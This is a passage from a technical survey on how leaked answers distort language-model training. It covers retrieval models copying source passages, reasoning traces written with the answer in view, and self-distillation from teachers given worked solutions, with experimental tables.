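Some language models search a collection of documents for help with each prediction. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, trained the search and the prediction together. The model receives a sentence $x$ with a hidden part $y$, gives each document $z$ a probability of being useful, and combines the predictions it makes with each one:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

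If a masked sentence came from Wikipedia and the model also searches Wikipedia, it may retrieve the passage that contains the original sentence, and it can then copy the hidden words. REALM therefore excludes that passage from the search during training.

Copying does most of its damage to the search. Training changes a document's score in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{p(y\mid x,z)}{p(y\mid x)} - 1\right) p(z\mid x)$$

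so a document gains if it predicts the hidden words better than the documents do on average. Suppose the search returns eight documents with equal probability. With the source passage, the model gives the right answer a probability of 1. With a different but relevant document it gives 0.4, and with each of the other six, 0.05. The source then receives a weight of 0.46 and the relevant document only 0.11. By the time the source holds half of the search probability, with the rest spread evenly, the overall probability of the right answer is 0.55. The relevant document now does worse than average, and training pushes its score down. If the trainer bars the source from the start, the relevant document's weight is 0.43.

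Guu and colleagues warned that without this rule the search system would learn to look for exact matches of wording and miss other kinds of relevance, but they did not publish a comparison with the rule switched off. Their comparison of ways to choose the hidden words shows that local clues can also weaken the training of a search system. Hiding names and dates, which often require outside knowledge, gave 38.2 per cent correct answers on a set of real search questions, while hiding random tokens gave 32.3 per cent.

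*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) addresses a more direct leak. Its model, RETRO, divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. To predict a chunk, RETRO retrieves passages similar to the previous chunk, along with the text that follows each passage. If it retrieves the previous chunk itself from the training document, the text that follows is the chunk it must predict. RETRO therefore discards every retrieved passage from the same document as the training text.

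This rule misses copies in other documents, such as quotations, licences and reposted articles. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, then measured the remaining overlap as the longest run of tokens that a test chunk shared with its closest matches in the training data, divided by the chunk's length. They then recalculated the results using only chunks whose overlap was within a chosen limit. At the strictest limit, 12.5 per cent, a chunk could share at most eight consecutive tokens with those matches.

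RETRO still predicted these chunks better than a comparable model without retrieval, so copying doesn't explain all of its advantage. The advantage grew when the test included chunks with more overlap, which suggests that copying explains some of it. Copying isn't necessarily a fault when the model is in use, since the model can still search the collection and may need to quote from it, but it makes the average test score a poor guide to how well the model handles new text.

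Neither rule is enough when the target is a future event, because any article published afterwards may report what happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) instead excludes information by date, so the model estimates the probability of an event using only information from before the prediction. A separate system, which has access to later information, determines what happened and scores the estimate.

Making the model answer before it sees the payoff also keeps luck from distorting its estimates. Suppose it must estimate the probability that action B pays 5 in the earlier gamble. If it could see the payoff first, it would learn to say 1 whenever B paid 5. Without that information, it gets the best average score by saying 0.5, because the scoring rule rewards estimates that match the true odds. A lucky guess may still score well, but luck averages out over many predictions.

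## Reasoning traces written with the answer in view

In the methods so far, the leak was in the model's own input. When models are trained to reason, the leak can instead be in the reasoning they learn from. Many training pipelines show a model the correct answer to a problem, ask it to write reasoning that reaches this answer, and then train on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt. Reasoning written this way is called an answer-conditioned trace.

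### Why pipelines show the answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced this step in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). A model attempts every problem in a training set, and the trainer fine-tunes the original model on the traces that end in the right answer. The improved model then tries the problems again. This loop eventually stalls because problems the model never solves contribute no traces.

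For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues mark the right answer in the prompt and ask the model to try again. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and they mark "grocery cart" as correct. If the new trace reaches the right answer, they add it to the training data without the label, as if the model had produced it without the hint.

They tested this on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 68.8 per cent without the hinted traces and 72.5 per cent with them. A single round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from below 1 per cent to 32 per cent. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent, but the hinted traces covered just 0.5 per cent of the training problems there.

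Zelikman and colleagues also found traces with a correct answer and poor reasoning. In some, the model stated that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option has it, without explaining why. Sampling more varied attempts instead of showing the answer made the problem worse, because the model reached more correct answers through faulty reasoning.

A model can also copy the answer outright. In *OpenMathInstruct-1*, Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024) gave the model Mixtral the full worked solution to each problem and asked it to write a program that solves it. Many of the programs simply printed the answer, in too many different ways to filter out. The researchers then replaced every calculated number in the worked solutions with a letter, so that 7 + 2 = 9 became 7 + 2 = M. The model could still follow the method but had to do the arithmetic itself. With these masked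 solutions, Mixtral found at least one correct program for 85.9 per cent of the training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 80.1 per cent without any solution.

### Why a correctness filter misses the difference

Let $x$ be the problem, $y$ the correct answer and $z$ a trace. A model that cannot see the answer samples its traces from $p(z \mid x)$. If the trainer keeps only the correct ones, Bayes' rule gives the distribution of those that remain:

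$$p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

When each trace leads to one definite answer, $p(y \mid x, z)$ is either 1 or 0. The formula then removes the traces that lead to a wrong answer and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Conditioning on the answer in this exact sense is therefore the same as sampling traces without showing the model the answer and keeping only those that reach it.

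A model with the answer in its prompt writes whatever its earlier training makes likely after such a prompt, rather than performing this calculation. Its traces therefore come from a different distribution, $q(z \mid x, y)$. Suppose that without the answer a model writes a sound derivation 20 per cent of the time, makes a lucky guess 5 per cent of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. After filtering for correct answers, four fifths of the remaining traces are sound derivations. If the model sees the answer, it may mostly write traces that state the answer first and then justify it. These all pass the filter, because it checks only the final answer.

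Models sometimes argue for answers they have not derived. In an experiment in *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), a model shown a wrong answer to a science question gave that answer 59.1 per cent of the time.

The difference between $p(z \mid x, y)$ and $q(z \mid x, y)$ also limits a theoretical argument in favour of showing the answer. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, define the quality $s(z)$ of a trace as the probability that the model gives the right answer after it. If $\mu$ is the average quality of blind traces, they prove that the average under $p(z \mid x, y)$ is

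$$\mu + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

which is never lower than $\mu$. In the example above, $\mu$ is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875, so the average rises to 1. This says only that correct traces are correct. The proof covers the exact distribution and not necessarily what a prompted model writes. The quality score also cannot penalise a leak, because a trace that simply states the answer makes that answer very likely.

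### One generator and two prompts

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had the open model Qwen3-8B write traces for the same mathematics problems under two prompts: a blind prompt containing only the problem, and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it.

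For each problem and prompt, Lee and colleagues had the model write two traces and kept the first correct one. They used only the 935 problems the model solved under both prompts. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the blind traces and another on the answer-conditioned traces, using the same recipe, and tested both without showing them any answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

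| Test | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva, graduate-level science | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025, olympiad problems | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 per cent on MATH-500 before this training, so training on the blind traces left its ability unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned traces reduced it. The loss was larger on harder problems, ranging from zero on the easiest level of MATH-500 to around 20 points on the two hardest.

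The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters against 24,700 for the blind traces. To test whether length caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart but kept the correct answer. A model trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0 per cent, so length was not the cause.

The damaged model gave no usable answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4 per cent for the blind-trained model. On problems that both models answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer traces than the blind-trained model, although it had trained on shorter ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had not learned to search for an unknown answer. However, the original model could already do this, so the training more likely overwrote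 that habit.

### What an early answer does

Lee and colleagues call a trace answer-first if the correct answer first appears in the opening fifth of the reasoning. They found that 26.6 per cent of the blind traces and 47.4 per cent of the answer-conditioned ones were answer-first. A blind trace can also be answer-first if the model finds the answer quickly and spends the rest of the trace checking it, or perhaps if the answer is a small number that appears in the working by coincidence.

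They next split the 935 problems according to whether the answer-conditioned trace stated the answer early, and trained a separate model on each group. They did the same with the blind traces for the same problems, in case one group of problems was simply less useful for training. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

| Problems | Blind traces | Answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stated early (438) | 94.0 | 64.2 |
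| Answer stated late or never (497) | 94.8 | 86.2 |

Training on the early group lowered the score by 29.8 points and training on the late group lowered it by 8.6, a difference of 21.2. Repeating the answer-conditioned training with two more seeds gave an average difference of 16.9 points. Traces with an early answer therefore cause most of the drop, but the others contribute to it too.

The answer's position in the trace does not alone explain this. Nearly half of the blind traces for the early group also stated the answer in the first fifth, yet the model trained on them scored 94.0 per cent.

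In each of the 438 early traces, Lee and colleagues then deleted the line that first stated the answer, which was about 1.4 per cent of a typical trace. Training on the edited traces gave 88.8 per cent instead of 64.2, recovering 83 per cent of the loss.

The way next-token training works may explain this. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A trace written without seeing the answer might count 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, subtract the 6 numbers counted twice, and arrive at 47. A trace written with the answer in view might open with "the answer should be 47" and then give the same counts.

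A model that learns from the second trace has to predict 47 from the question alone, so it would have to do the whole calculation internally, just as a path-star model has to complete the backward walk before it writes the leading node. Teacher forcing then puts 47 in the input, so the model can again copy the answer at a later step instead of calculating it. Deleting the opening line removes both problems. In a blind trace that reaches 47 early, at least some of the working comes first.

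Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation. They describe the harmful traces more generally, as samples from a distribution that a model cannot follow without the answer. One of their measurements fits the idea that the model learned to guess first. The damaged model stated its final answer within the first fifth of the trace in 74.2 per cent of its wrong traces and 44.7 per cent of its right ones. This is weak support, because harder problems may also encourage early guessing.

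The trained model partly learns to state the answer early. On problems solved by all three models (the trained, the blind-trained and the original), it did so 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 35.8 per cent for the blind-trained model. Some of this gap arises because its traces are longer, so the first fifth of each contains more text. Counting a fixed number of characters from the start instead reduces the gap to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

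### Seeing the answer without arguing for it

The prompt in the main experiment both revealed the answer and asked the model to reason toward it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the answer visible and changing the instruction. A "derive-first" instruction told the model to work the problem out from scratch and give the answer only at the end. Two more neutral instructions, "final-check" and "out-of-band", came even closer to blind generation.

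The table compares these instructions with the other remedies. The last column shows how much of the 16.2-point loss on MATH-500 each one recovers.

| Remedy | MATH-500 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the answer | 95.1 | all |
| Show it with the out-of-band instruction | 94.3 | 95% |
| Show it with the final-check instruction | 93.7 | 91% |
| Show it with the derive-first instruction | 90.7 | 73% |
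| Drop the traces that state it early | 85.1 | 38% |

Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to argue toward the answer. Under the neutral instructions, seeing the answer lowered the score by only about one point. The true drop may be nearer two, because Lee and colleagues trained those models with a different memory-saving method, and a blind-trained model scored 96.2 per cent with that method in a single run.

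The table omits deleting the answer-stating line because they tried it only on the early traces, where there was more loss to recover. Deleting the line seems better than dropping those traces, which discards 47 per cent of the data and leaves most of the loss. Neither repair is needed if the pipeline can generate traces without showing the model the answer.

The main experiment does not cover the problems STaR was designed for, because Qwen3-8B had solved all 935 without help. Lee and colleagues therefore also built training sets as STaR does, with blind traces for the problems a model solved and answer-conditioned traces for those it failed. Adding the answer-conditioned traces lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 95.2 to 91.2 per cent and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another open reasoning model, from 92.2 to 90.7 per cent.

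Answer-conditioned traces made up 45.8 per cent of the first set and 27.6 per cent of the second. If the harm were proportional to their share, the losses would have been about 7.4 and 2.0 points instead of 4.0 and 1.5. The extra problems may have offset part of the damage. A developer who compared only the scores before and after training could easily overlook the loss, because the DeepSeek model still gained 11 points from its starting score of 79.6 per cent.

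These losses conflict with the gains that Zelikman and colleagues reported in 2022, but the settings differ a lot. Their model, GPT-J, was a weak reasoner that wrote short explanations, so it had little ability to lose in long searches. Its clearest gain on a standard test was on multiple-choice questions, a format in which Lee and colleagues found no harm.

### Other models, code and multiple choice

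Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven more reasoning models, each trained on its own traces. Before training, they measured how much more often each model stated the answer early when it could see the answer than when it could not. The first column of figures shows this difference in percentage points.

| Model | Rise in early answers | Original score | After blind traces | After answer-conditioned traces |
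|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

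The rise in early answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss. For four of the models, Lee and colleagues recorded a prediction before they measured the loss, and the errors ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points. A developer could therefore screen a model for this problem without training anything.

Eight models are a small sample, though, and the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.79 to 0.99. Six of the eight rows come from a single training run. The last row is hard to interpret because even blind traces lowered that model's score by 12 points. Lee and colleagues left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, after both of its trained versions fell below 5 per cent. None of the eight models has more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown how large the loss would be in much larger models.

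Answer-conditioned traces also do harm when one model is trained on another's traces. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on answer-conditioned traces from Llama-Nemotron-8B than when trained on blind traces from the same source. The same comparison with traces from GLM-Z1-9B showed a drop of 10.2 points. The result was less stable when the small Qwen3-1.7B was trained on traces from Qwen3-8B, with changes of −16.8, +0.2 and −4.0 points over three runs.

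The loss was similar in programming, where the hint was a reference solution and Lee and colleagues kept only traces whose code passed the tests. After training on answer-conditioned traces, Qwen3-8B solved 58.8 per cent of the problems in MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, compared with 68.3 per cent after training on blind traces. On HumanEval+, a similar set, it solved 63.6 per cent compared with 72.8 per cent, but this difference was only 1.6 standard errors. The first fifth of the trace repeated part of the reference solution word for word in 13.0 per cent of answer-conditioned traces and 1.3 per cent of blind ones.

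Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model trained on answer-conditioned traces scored 40.2 per cent and the blind-trained model 37.6. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, the scores were 54.0 and 54.8. They infer that the harm is limited to tasks that require a derivation. Alternatively, training on mathematics traces may have had little effect on how the models approached questions in other subjects. They did not train on answer-conditioned traces for multiple-choice questions, so the results cannot separate these explanations.

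### How TRICE replaces the hinted traces

In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) deal with the same bias by using hinted traces only as a starting point. Their method, TRICE, tries to increase the total probability of the right answer over all the traces that the model might write. The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x, y)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\right]$$

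The average is over the exact distribution $p(z \mid x, y)$, so the right traces to train on are those the model writes without seeing the answer and that reach the correct answer.

TRICE keeps one trace in memory for each problem and can use an answer-conditioned prompt to write the first. Whenever training returns to the problem, the model writes a new trace without the answer, which replaces the old one only if it is correct. If the model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, it should replace the hinted trace after about 20 visits. If it never solves the problem, the hinted trace stays throughout training, so this remedy is least effective on the problems where the model most needed a hint.

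Phan and colleagues identify another bias in STaR. Because its objective is to maximise the expected number of correct answers, it weights each problem's gradient by the model's current chance of solving it. A problem solved 1 per cent of the time counts a fiftieth as much as one solved half the time, so training may neglect the hardest problems.

TRICE averaged 72.8 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, and 74.7 per cent on GSM8K, while STaR scored 62.0 and 53.5. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the hints, because STaR also trained repeatedly on a fixed set of traces and used only the model's most likely attempt. A plain method that samples several blind traces and trains on the correct ones beat TRICE on GSM8K, with 77.9 per cent, but did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, with 64.6.

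Phan and colleagues also tried training a second model to write traces with the answer in view. It learned to write almost exactly like a model that couldn't see the answer until the end of the trace, where it gave the correct answer even when its reasoning had led to a different one. Lee and colleagues' early-answer measure would not detect this leak, since the answer appears only at the end. A later paper, *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), also trains an answer-conditioned model alongside the main one.

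### Results that favour showing the answer

Several studies report that answer-conditioned traces help, mostly in reinforcement learning on problems that a model rarely solves. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct explain known answers and added these explanations to its training. The model then solved 23 per cent of the problems at the hardest level of MATH within four attempts, compared with 2 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 12 per cent after a version that added expert-written solutions. The study did not compare the explanations with correct blind traces for the same problems, so its result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' findings, since a flawed trace may be worse than a blind one but still much better than none.

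Lin and colleagues also report gains. After they trained Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning on a broad set of questions, it scored 40.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 35.0 per cent for a standard method without answer-conditioned traces. In their prompt, they ask the model for an explanation that leads to the answer, much like the instruction that caused most of the harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment. But they also tell it to write as if it were discovering the solution for the first time, and removing that instruction often made training unstable.

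Their method has two more safeguards. It gives no weight to an answer-conditioned trace unless that trace makes the right answer more likely than the model's blind traces do on average, and it keeps training the model to solve problems from the question alone. Dropping the question-only training was especially harmful in mathematics.

Researchers disagree about whether a trace should contain failed attempts. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (2026) treats the removal of trial and error as an advantage of knowing the answer. That makes sense if the aim is a short explanation, but a model that has to find an unknown answer may need practice at abandoning a bad approach.

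How much the hint reveals also matters. In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave hints only on problems where every attempt had failed. Abstract hints, which named the knowledge needed but not the steps, raised average scores by 0.8 to 1.8 points on three models. Hints that revealed more of the answer gave worse results, and showing the answer itself lowered performance. However, *QuestA* (2025) reports an average gain of 2.82 points from partial solutions.

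Chen and colleagues' prompt told the model not to accept the answer blindly, but showing the answer still did harm. This suggests that a neutral instruction may not be enough in reinforcement learning, where the model earns its reward for a correct final answer and can copy that answer from the prompt regardless of the instruction.

*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that most directly challenges a rule of always generating traces without access to the answer. In its method, SPLICE, the model that writes the trace never sees the solution. A second model, which does see it, detects where progress stops, cuts the trace back to the last useful step, and inserts a hint in the first model's style. The hint may name only the next goal, but after repeated failures it can carry out the one step that the first model is stuck on.

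Mahdavi and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on several sets of traces. Proofs were marked out of 7.

| Training traces | Number | AIME 2024–2026 | Average proof mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, right and wrong | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 |
| Unaided, correct only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 |
| Repaired with hints where needed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 |

SPLICE's hint placement may not explain the whole gain. The repaired set is more than twice the size of the set of correct unaided traces, and the hints came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have added knowledge that the writer lacked. But the result agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding about instructions. Because the writer cannot see the answer, it still has to work toward it and cannot simply justify a known conclusion.

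The inserted hints also remain in the training traces, so the trained model has to learn to predict them, as with Trelawney's spans. It began to write similar prompts to itself at difficult points. When the writer failed to solve a problem unaided, there was no correct blind trace to compare with the repaired one. Lee and colleagues' matched comparison has the same gap, because it leaves out every problem that the model could not solve blind.

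## Teacher models that see the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, a student model attempts each problem from the question alone, and a teacher scores every token of the attempt. The teacher is a copy of the student that is also given privileged information, usually a worked solution. The student never trains on text written by a model that was given the solution, but the solution can still affect it through the teacher's scores.

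### How the teacher's scores train the student

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set out the method step by step in a review of the field. The student receives the prompt $x$ and writes an attempt $\hat{y}$. The teacher receives $x$, the privileged information $c$ and the student's attempt, and writes nothing of its own. At each position, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the attempt so far. The student does the same without $c$. If $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, the loss is

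$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{n}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, c, \hat{y}_{<n})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x, c, \hat{y}_{<n})}{p_S(v \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. The gradient on the student's score for token $v$ is proportional to $p_S(v) - p_T(v)$. Training therefore raises the scores of tokens that are more probable under the teacher than under the student, and lowers the others. In the standard version, training updates only the student, and the teacher keeps the model's initial weights.

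"On-policy" means the student learns from its own attempts, including the positions it reaches after a mistake. Reinforcement learning does this too, but it typically gives one reward for a whole attempt, whereas the teacher gives a signal at every token. Robert and Qader report that the original version needed one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, versus eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens for a standard reinforcement-learning method. However, each training step took nearly twice as long on an eight-billion-parameter model (20.6 seconds versus 11.2).

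### A search that the teacher does not need

Suppose the question is which two primes multiply to give 391. A student that cannot see the answer can test the primes in order. It finds that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 all fail, and that 391 divided by 17 is 23.

Now suppose the student has ruled out 2 and written "next, try". It gives 3 a probability of 0.90 and 17 a probability of 0.01. The teacher has 17 × 23 in its prompt, so it might give 3 a probability of 0.10 and 17 a probability of 0.85. The gradient then lowers the student's score for 3 and raises its score for 17, although none of the student's work so far points to 17.

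For 221 the same teacher would favour 13, and for 437 it would favour 19. If the student cannot tell these problems apart before doing any division, it minimises its loss by averaging the teacher's probabilities over them. If the three numbers were equally common, it would learn to guess 13, 17 and 19 about a third of the time each. The teacher's scores have therefore trained the student to skip testing the primes in order, even though that method always works.

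A wrong guess would do little harm if the student then tested it and tried another prime. But a teacher that is shown the result should be less likely to write "check" or "wait", so training on its scores may also weaken the student's habit of testing guesses.

The imitation gap is the loss of performance that arises when a student copies a teacher whose choices depend on information the student doesn't have. Robert and Qader take the term from Weihs and colleagues, who showed that such a student averages over the missing information and can learn a provably poor strategy. They contrast this with a self-driving car that learned from a teacher with an exact map of the scene. The car had only a camera, but it could recover the information it needed from the image.

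Mathematics falls between these cases. As in the path-star task, the prompt determines the answer, so the student has all the information it needs. But the teacher's choice already depends on the result before the student has computed it.

### The evidence behind the 17 per cent loss

Robert and Qader cite losses of up to 17 per cent on thinking models, which write a long chain of thought, often with false starts and checks, before they answer. The figure comes from *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), in which Kaur, Ri and colleagues trained five such models on 15,000 mathematics problems. They gave the teacher the full reference solution and capped each training attempt at 4,096 tokens. They then tested the students on three 30-problem competitions, with 16 attempts per problem and up to 38,912 tokens per attempt.

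| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The 17 per cent loss, equal to 6.4 percentage points, is therefore the worst of five results, and the average relative loss is about half as large. When Kaur and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, every run scored below its starting model.

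The short training attempts cannot alone explain the loss, even though the students practised with a cap of 4,096 tokens and had nearly ten times as many in the test. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B under the same cap, with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent when the teacher did not see the solution, but fell from 37.2 to 35.0 per cent when it did.

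The students also wrote shorter answers. They matched or beat the original models when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and fell behind only when the limit allowed a longer search. When Kaur and colleagues had the teacher solve the problems with the solution in view, it also wrote shorter answers but stayed accurate. The students had learned to answer briefly without having the solutions that kept the teacher's short answers accurate, as would be expected from an imitation gap.

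The teacher's token-level scores often discouraged reconsideration. In one extreme case, in an attempt that reached the right answer, the teacher with privileged information gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Across all five models, the number of checking words per thousand tokens fell by 17 per cent after training, but the number of backtracking words fell by only 2 per cent. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the missing words caused the loss of accuracy.

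*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), by an overlapping group of researchers, had already reported losses of 8.3 to 10.8 points when Qwen3-4B trained with its thinking mode on. When thinking was off during training and on during testing, the model largely kept its accuracy. Kaur and colleagues later found the same.

### What to show the teacher

Robert and Qader propose that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it when the model is in use, and risky if the student has to assume it. They rank the common kinds by this criterion. The examples below apply their ranking to the factoring problem, starting with the riskiest kind.

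| Privileged information | Example for 391 |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 17 and 23 |
| Worked solution | 391 = 17 × 23, and both factors are prime |
| Full chain of thought | each failed division, then 391 ÷ 17 = 23 |
| Plan | test the primes in order up to the square root |
| Rubric | a good answer names two primes and checks their product |
| Feedback on an error | 13 does not divide 391 |

They warn that the literature only partly supports this order. In its favour, they cite an experiment on a Chinese exam benchmark. The student scored 59.5 when its teacher saw only the final answer, 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, and 71.3 when the teacher had step-by-step hints. But the teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the experiment did not test self-distillation.

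Kaur and colleagues' results go against the top of the ranking. In their experiments, the final answer alone did less harm than the full solution, and left the students close to their original accuracy at long lengths. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a worked solution made the word "wait" about a third as likely as it was without privileged information, while an answer that matched the student's own left it about 70 per cent as likely. A possible reason is that an answer shows where the reasoning should end, while a worked solution also affects the many small choices along the way. Information that presupposes more of the result therefore doesn't necessarily change the teacher's scores more.

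There may be no ranking of hints that holds in every setting. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the teacher a full solution, a named strategy, a general framing of the problem, the problem's category, or the answer alone. The best choice varied with the task and the student's size. The initial distance between teacher and student did not predict which choice was best.

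One alternative is to give the teacher a description of the problem's structure instead of its solution. In *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate model turn each solution into a starting state, a goal, a set of constraints and a path of steps. Each step specifies an operation, the conditions it needs and the state it leads to. For factoring 391, the constraints could include that the smaller factor is below 20, and the path could be to divide by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder. This method changes only the teacher's prompt, not the student or the loss.

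The structural method averaged 43.1, 64.3 and 65.4 per cent accuracy across three competitions for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 41.1, 61.7 and 63.6 per cent for standard self-distillation. These figures overstate the accuracy of every method, because Zhao and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model for each competition using the scores on that same competition. When they used one version of each model for all three competitions, the structural method scored 0.7 points lower than standard self-distillation on the smallest model, the same on the middle one and 0.7 points higher on the largest, so the evidence that structure improves accuracy is weak.

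In control experiments, they gave the four-billion-parameter teacher the structure of a different problem, and the student averaged 61.8 per cent, the same as the untrained model. When they scrambled the order of the steps, the student averaged 62.2 per cent. In this setting, the teacher's guidance helped only when it concerned the right problem.

### Teachers without the solution

When self-distillation succeeds, the worked solution may not be the reason. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a worked solution to a different problem and still found gains. Two later audits examined the question further.

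A teacher that is an exact copy of the student and has no privileged information would give the same scores as the student and teach it nothing. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, kept the teacher and student different with a switch in Qwen3's prompt format that turns a separate thinking block on or off. They set this switch independently for the teacher, the student's training attempts and the final test. This let them compare a teacher that saw the solution with one that saw only the problem, with everything else the same.

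The largest lasting gains came when a teacher with thinking on trained a student with thinking off, and the student was also tested with thinking off. These gains remained when the solution was removed from the teacher's prompt. After 100 training steps, students whose teacher saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teacher also saw the solution, by 1.4 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 15.2 points with the four-billion model and 8.6 points with the eight-billion model. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance. When students were tested with thinking on, the differences were small and mixed. Standard self-distillation gave no lasting gain when teacher, student and test all used the same mode.

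Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern "reasoning arbitrage", because the student with thinking off learns some of what the same model can already do with thinking on. The gain depends on the teacher's thinking mode rather than its access to the solution.

This was not because the teacher failed to use the solution. On problems that the four-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times in a row, seeing the solution raised the teacher's accuracy from 1 to 64 per cent. It also helped the teacher recover from a student's mistake, raising the success rate from 66 to 88.5 per cent. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether an attempt was correct so far, it detected at most about a quarter of the errors, even with the solution in view. The teacher could use the solution to solve the problem again without locating the student's mistake.

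He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They kept thinking off throughout and first trained students with the plain KL loss. The 1.7-billion-parameter student moved closer to its teacher, but its answers shrank from about 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8 to about 9.4 per cent.

The original method clips the loss, capping how much any one token in the vocabulary can contribute. He and colleagues found that students trained this way moved away from the teacher, wrote longer answers and became more accurate. The eight-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 26.3 to 49.6 per cent.

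Capping each word's contribution to the loss can reverse the direction of training. Suppose there are only two possible next words, "wait" and "so". The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives "wait" 0.2 and "so" 0.8. The word "so" contributes 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.38, to the loss. If the cap is lower than that, this term becomes a constant and no longer affects training. That leaves only the term for "wait", 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), which the student can reduce by making "wait" more likely, even though the teacher gives "wait" a lower probability than the student does. He and colleagues prove that the clipped loss has the same gradient as moving toward an altered target, which in this example gives "wait" a probability of 0.6.

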